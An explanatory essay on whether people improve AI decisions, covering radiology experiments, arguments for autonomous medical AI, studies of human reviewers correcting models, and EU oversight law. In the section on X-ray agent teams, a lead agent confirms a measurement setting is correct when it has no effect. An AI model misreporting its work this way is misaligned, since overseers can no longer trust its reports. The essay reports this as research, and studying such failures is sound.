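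Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions with 90% accuracy, a person answers them with 80% accuracy, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26% of the questions, with the model right on 18% of all questions and the person right on 8%. If the person insists on their own answer in half of each group, they correct 4% of all the answers and make 9% wrong. A person who can't tell which disagreements they are right about would do best to accept the model's answer every time.

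A doctor with AI can do better than a doctor without it and still do worse than the AI alone. A hospital that would never let the AI work alone may care only about whether the AI improves the doctor's performance. Complementarity is a harder test because the combination must outperform the better of the two working alone. The meta-analysis suggests that few combinations pass it when the AI already outperforms the person.

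### Information the model lacks

People often know things about a case that a model doesn't, which is a good reason to expect the two together to do better than either alone. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with a model's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history included the treating doctor's reason for the scan, vital signs and laboratory results. The model had learned from about 250,000 X-rays but did not use the history.

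The researchers used the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By that standard, the model was more accurate than 78% of the participants. Its AUC was 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions and the participants' judgements would have reached 0.88.

The clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the right answers by 4.0%. When shown the model's predictions, the radiologists moved their estimates towards them but did not become more accurate on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the model gave a finding a very low probability and reduced it when the model gave an intermediate one. Radiologists also took about 4% longer per patient when they had the predictions.

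This experiment provided the data for the chest X-ray analysis in which experience didn't predict who gained from the model. Agarwal and colleagues mention a newer analysis in which radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more. That would make sense if knowing when to defer to the model matters more than knowing a lot of radiology, although a correlation can't establish this.

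### Two errors in weighing the evidence

Agarwal and colleagues explain the disappointing average by describing how each radiologist combined two pieces of evidence. They work with odds, the probability that a finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent, and take logarithms so that pieces of evidence add up:

log odds after seeing the prediction = b × (evidence from the prediction) + d × (log odds before seeing it)

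Someone who weighed the evidence perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, which means the radiologists gave the model's predictions far too little weight. They call this error automation neglect. Automation neglect can't explain why some predictions did harm, because a person who makes only this error still adjusts their judgment in the right direction, but too little.

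The harm came from a second error, which the researchers call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the model's prediction as separate from their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 40%, and the model puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the prediction looks like new evidence that the finding is present. If the radiologist counted it fully as separate evidence, their estimate would rise to 72%. With the researchers' estimates of b and d, it would rise to about 50%.

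But the model may have given 30% because of the same shadow, which the radiologist has already taken into account. In that case the prediction adds little, or is even mildly reassuring, since the model would often give a higher probability if the finding were there. The right estimate would then be 40% or lower. Going higher would be similar to the mistake made by the Danish doctors who counted a redundant signal as extra evidence.

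In 22.5% of the assessments, the prediction seemed to point one way but, combined with the radiologist's own reading, pointed the other. Seeing the prediction made those estimates less accurate, by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another 25.1%, the radiologists moved in the right direction without going too far, and their estimates improved by 0.095. In the remaining 52.4%, they risked overreacting and their estimates got worse by 0.032, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out overall.

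Telling radiologists to trust the model more would address only their tendency to give its predictions too little weight. If they still treated a prediction as independent of their own reading of the image, they could end up further from the right answer in many cases. They would have to learn what the model adds to that reading, which is hard without feedback on both their readings and the model's predictions.

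### Sending each case to a person or the model

An organisation could avoid both errors by not showing radiologists the predictions. Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether each case should go to the model alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist who could see the prediction. They based this on the model's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of a missed diagnosis.

For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the model should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If it costs much more, the model should decide only the cases where it gives a very low probability, and radiologists should read the uncertain ones, about half of the total, mostly without seeing the prediction. The researchers estimate that this split would produce better decisions than having radiologists read everything, and would save about $4.90 of the $10 that a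 reading costs. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should go to radiologists who see the prediction.

This is a calculation from experimental data, not a trial of a working system. A radiologist who received only the uncertain cases might read them differently. The model dates from 2019 and gave probabilities for particular findings. Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI. A radiologist can't easily separate their own opinion from a drafted report to combine the two by formula.

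### The case for AI working alone

Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in JAMA with three co-authors in August 2026. They argue that AI alone will probably soon provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, in five tasks: taking a patient's history, working out possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to do some medical work alone by 2030.

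Medical Economics and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) describe the comparisons behind the argument, including these four.

| Measure | AI alone | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis ranked first in complex cases | 60% of 377 cases (ChatGPT o3) | 15.9% of a 302-case subset |
| Appropriate treatment in 159 simulated consultations | 90% (Google's AMIE) | 37% |
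| Median score for diagnostic reasoning | 92% (GPT-4) | 76%, with access to GPT-4 |
| Median time to reach the right insulin dose | 15 days (a voice-based AI) | more than 56 days |

Only the third row compares AI alone with doctors who could use it. Those doctors consulted GPT-4 while working through the cases rather than reviewing a finished answer, so we can't tell from the gap how often they would have made one worse. The other rows are evidence that the AI was better, but not that a doctor checking its work would make it worse. The essay relies mainly on Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis for that second claim.

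Emanuel and his co-authors give two reasons why doctors would be poor supervisors. The first is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained people. The second is deskilling, for which they cite the fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors. Later studies in Norway and Japan did not reproduce that result.

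They acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from written cases and simulations, and that some recent studies found doctors doing as well as AI or better. They also make an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists. Two of them have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI. That is a reason to check their choice of studies, but it doesn't make the studies wrong. The models they cite are now old, so current ones probably do better on the same tests.

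Some critics questioned whether the tests measure good care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji argues that doing better on measurable steps, such as choosing the right test, doesn't always make patients healthier. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested AI that supported clinicians, though, so Emanuel could reply that the clinicians failed to use good advice. Settling the matter would require comparing the health of real patients treated by AI alone with that of patients whose doctors review the AI's output, and neither side has that comparison.

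Others want to keep doctors for different reasons. Wachter (2026), in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, agrees that AI will eventually summarise a messy case accurately, but thinks the essay undervalues what else doctors bring and patients want. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, insists that "physicians have to be in the loop". According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that a person must remain accountable for treatment decisions, however accurate AI becomes at diagnosis.

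These may all be good reasons for a patient to have a doctor, but they aren't evidence that the doctor will catch the AI's mistakes. A hospital could accept Parsons and Rodman's argument and have a doctor discuss the options with the patient and take responsibility for the treatment, yet still make it hard for that doctor to change the AI's diagnosis without a second opinion.

### Errors that people can still correct

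A reviewer who is less accurate than a model may still be right in some cases where the model is wrong. Shi and colleagues measured how often this happens. They recruited 416 people online, who made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items. The tasks included checking facts, deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and recognising deception by a model. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and the most common answer was used as the human judgement.

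Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. They often made different mistakes.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items, or 36.7% of the items Sonnet got wrong. Someone who always chose the right answer when either Sonnet or the people had it would reach 78.0% accuracy. But replacing all of Sonnet's answers with the people's would lower accuracy by 2.8 points, because there were more items that only Sonnet got right than items that only the people got right.

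A second model was less useful than people as a source of different answers. On the held-out test items, an ideal choice between people and either Sonnet or Google's Gemini would have been right about 78% to 79% of the time, compared with 74.9% for an ideal choice between the two models. An organisation that replaced its human reviewers with a second model could therefore lose some corrections, even if that model was as accurate as the people.

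The possible gain is this large partly because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for models, with accuracy below 70% in an initial test. A reviewer can't raise accuracy by more than the model's error rate, e. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, review can add at most one percentage point.

### Assistance that hides errors

AI could also help people who find it hard to review a model's work. Shi and colleagues tried two methods. In one, Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Gemini divided the task into parts, suggested answers to the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

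| | Three answers from Sonnet: without help, then with it | Task divided by Gemini: without help, then with it |
|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy on all items | 62.5%, then 61.7% | 62.5%, then 64.5% |
| People's accuracy where that model was wrong | 36.7%, then 20.6% | 36.2%, then 21.8% |
| Change in accuracy where that model was right | up 7.3 points | up 11.5 points |

With either method, people agreed with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but people missed about two-fifths of the corrections they would have made alone. In one set of detailed plans for agents, the share of unsafe plans they recognised fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's answers and 84.9% with Gemini's parts.

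Offering several answers did not work as well as one might hope, because people rarely chose the right answer when it was on the list but Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong. In a test about deception, they did so in only 11% of the cases where they picked an answer from the list. Dividing up the task also had a problem. On questions about culture, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its work instead of doing the parts that were difficult for it.

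The raters were not experts in these subjects, and a specialist might have kept more right answers. Shi and colleagues describe the results as observational comparisons, so they can't say that the assistance caused the whole change. The models that gave advice couldn't search the web, while the versions the researchers scored could on two of the eight sets of questions. People may therefore have seen advice that differed from the answer counted as the model's.

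Reviewers may benefit more from help finding evidence than from suggested answers. In the fact-checking study by Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, people relied on the AI more appropriately when it showed them search results and evidence without its own verdict. A hospital could apply this by having software show doctors relevant evidence without suggesting an answer, such as last year's X-ray beside the new one, or the sentence in a patient's record that conflicts with a draft.

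### Why choosing between answers is difficult

Shi and colleagues also tried to capture the possible gain without changing what people saw. They collected answers from people and models separately, then used software to choose between them, for example by taking the more confident answer. They tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and pairings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than that of the better source alone.

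The software couldn't detect the model's errors well enough. The models' stated confidence predicted which answers were right with an AUC of 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker predictor, at 0.64. Software that chose according to the content of the question recovered more of the people's corrections but also replaced more of the model's right answers, so it raised both c and w.

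This looks much worse than Agarwal and colleagues' calculation for X-rays. The two aren't directly comparable, since Agarwal and colleagues had professional readers, a single kind of image and a model whose low probabilities were usually reliable, while Shi and colleagues had online raters and eight very different sets of questions. Routing therefore seems most promising for a narrow task with plenty of past cases. It will still miss confident mistakes, because no rule based on the model's confidence would send them to a person.

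### A scientist working with a team of agents

Experts can also contribute by working alongside a model instead of approving its finished answers. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which one scientist worked with a team of AI agents to study films of tiny crystals. A lead agent directed others that ran the X-ray instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. The sessions took more than 50 hours altogether.

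Afterwards, another AI system read all the messages to work out who had made, noticed and fixed each error. The table shows who first noticed the errors.

| Experiment | Errors in the record | Noticed by the scientist | Noticed by the lead agent | Noticed by the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 | 20% | 47% | 33% |
| 2 | 162 | 9% | 41% | 51% |
| 3 | 143 | 18% | 48% | 34% |

These percentages are shares of the errors that somebody noticed, not catch rates, because the record doesn't include errors that everyone missed. The agents' shares also include many errors they had made themselves. If those are excluded, the scientist noticed about as many errors as the lead agent in the first experiment and somewhat fewer in the third.

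The scientist's contributions often depended on knowing what a sensible result should look like. In the third experiment, the scientist had asked for measurements as little as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the setting was correct. But when the scientist looked at a plot, the measurements still lay on a 0.05 mm grid, because the setting had no effect. The scientist also noticed that the agents had started to favour a different arrangement of crystals from the one they were supposed to study. The agents had the data in both cases, but apparently did not expect anything different.

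The agents also caught the scientist's mistakes, such as a wrong data folder and a value that was off by a factor of ten. After the scientist had noticed a strange result, the agents were much better placed to read long logs and find the faulty line of code. Luthra and colleagues conclude that people and agents can find different kinds of error. The examples fit that conclusion, but all three experiments involved a single scientist and no comparison group, so it is unclear how much a less experienced person would have noticed.

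An expert may contribute little to the original ideas and still have work to do. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper that solved a decades-old problem about finding minimum spanning trees, the sets of links that connect all the points in a network with the lowest total weight. They credited an AI with the main ideas. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the argument. They needed training to follow a long proof, even one that somebody else had found, but they did not need to be better than the AI at inventing algorithms.

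### Checks that need no tacit knowledge

Software can take over some of this checking. In a computer-checked proof, the author writes the theorem and every step in a formal language, and a program uses fixed rules to test whether each step follows from the ones before it. The test doesn't rely on a sense of whether the argument looks right, and neither fatigue nor fluent writing affects the result.

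Such a check can let people use results from a model that is far better than they are at mathematics, because checking each step of a proof takes no mathematical ability, even though producing the proof may take a great deal. The hard part for a person is then making sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. A program could correctly verify a proof of the wrong theorem, much as the program in the resignations example could correctly find 97% of the people who fitted a meaningless definition.

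Outside mathematics, software can usually check only part of an answer. Luthra and colleagues' agents used a dedicated program for calculations about X-rays and materials, with values from an established database, so nobody had to trust a language model's arithmetic. A hospital's software could check that a report names the correct patient and side of the body. It couldn't check by fixed rules whether a faint line is the edge of a collapsed lung, so reviewers still need a trained eye for that.

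When an organisation automates such checks, the errors left for its reviewers are rarer and take more judgement to catch. Checking therefore becomes harder, and reviewers must also meet a stricter break-even rule.

### What the law requires of overseers

European law will require human oversight of many AI systems, whether or not it improves accuracy. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of systems classed as high-risk, including many used in hiring and lending, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what a system can and can't do, watch for problems, interpret the output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, ignore or reverse the output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone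 acts on it. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU AI Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, writes that most global companies now have until December 2027. She complains that nobody has explained exactly how to comply or who the overseer should be. She also mentions a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs because they had used AI to do the grading. A company could therefore formally have a human reviewer and still get no independent judgement.

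The legal scholar Ben Green criticised such requirements before the EU adopted the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the requirements could therefore do harm by making a faulty algorithm seem safe and letting the agency that chose it blame the person who approved its output.

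Article 14 addresses part of this criticism, since it mentions automation bias and gives duties to the developer as well as the overseer. But awareness may not be enough, because the doctors in Pakistan who followed wrong advice had all taken a course on AI. The article also sets no minimum correction rate and no limit on wrongful overrides, so an overseer could have every power it lists and still make the decisions less accurate. The duty still has a purpose, because a person who can stop a system may prevent a disaster that average accuracy would not reveal, and someone refused a loan may deserve a human explanation even if the refusal was correct.

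Green proposed that before a government agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends. The public could then review the decision. A hospital could produce such evidence by measuring its radiologists' c and w on past cases with known outcomes. If w were above the break-even limit, the hospital would have to change how the radiologists review or give a reason other than accuracy for keeping the review.
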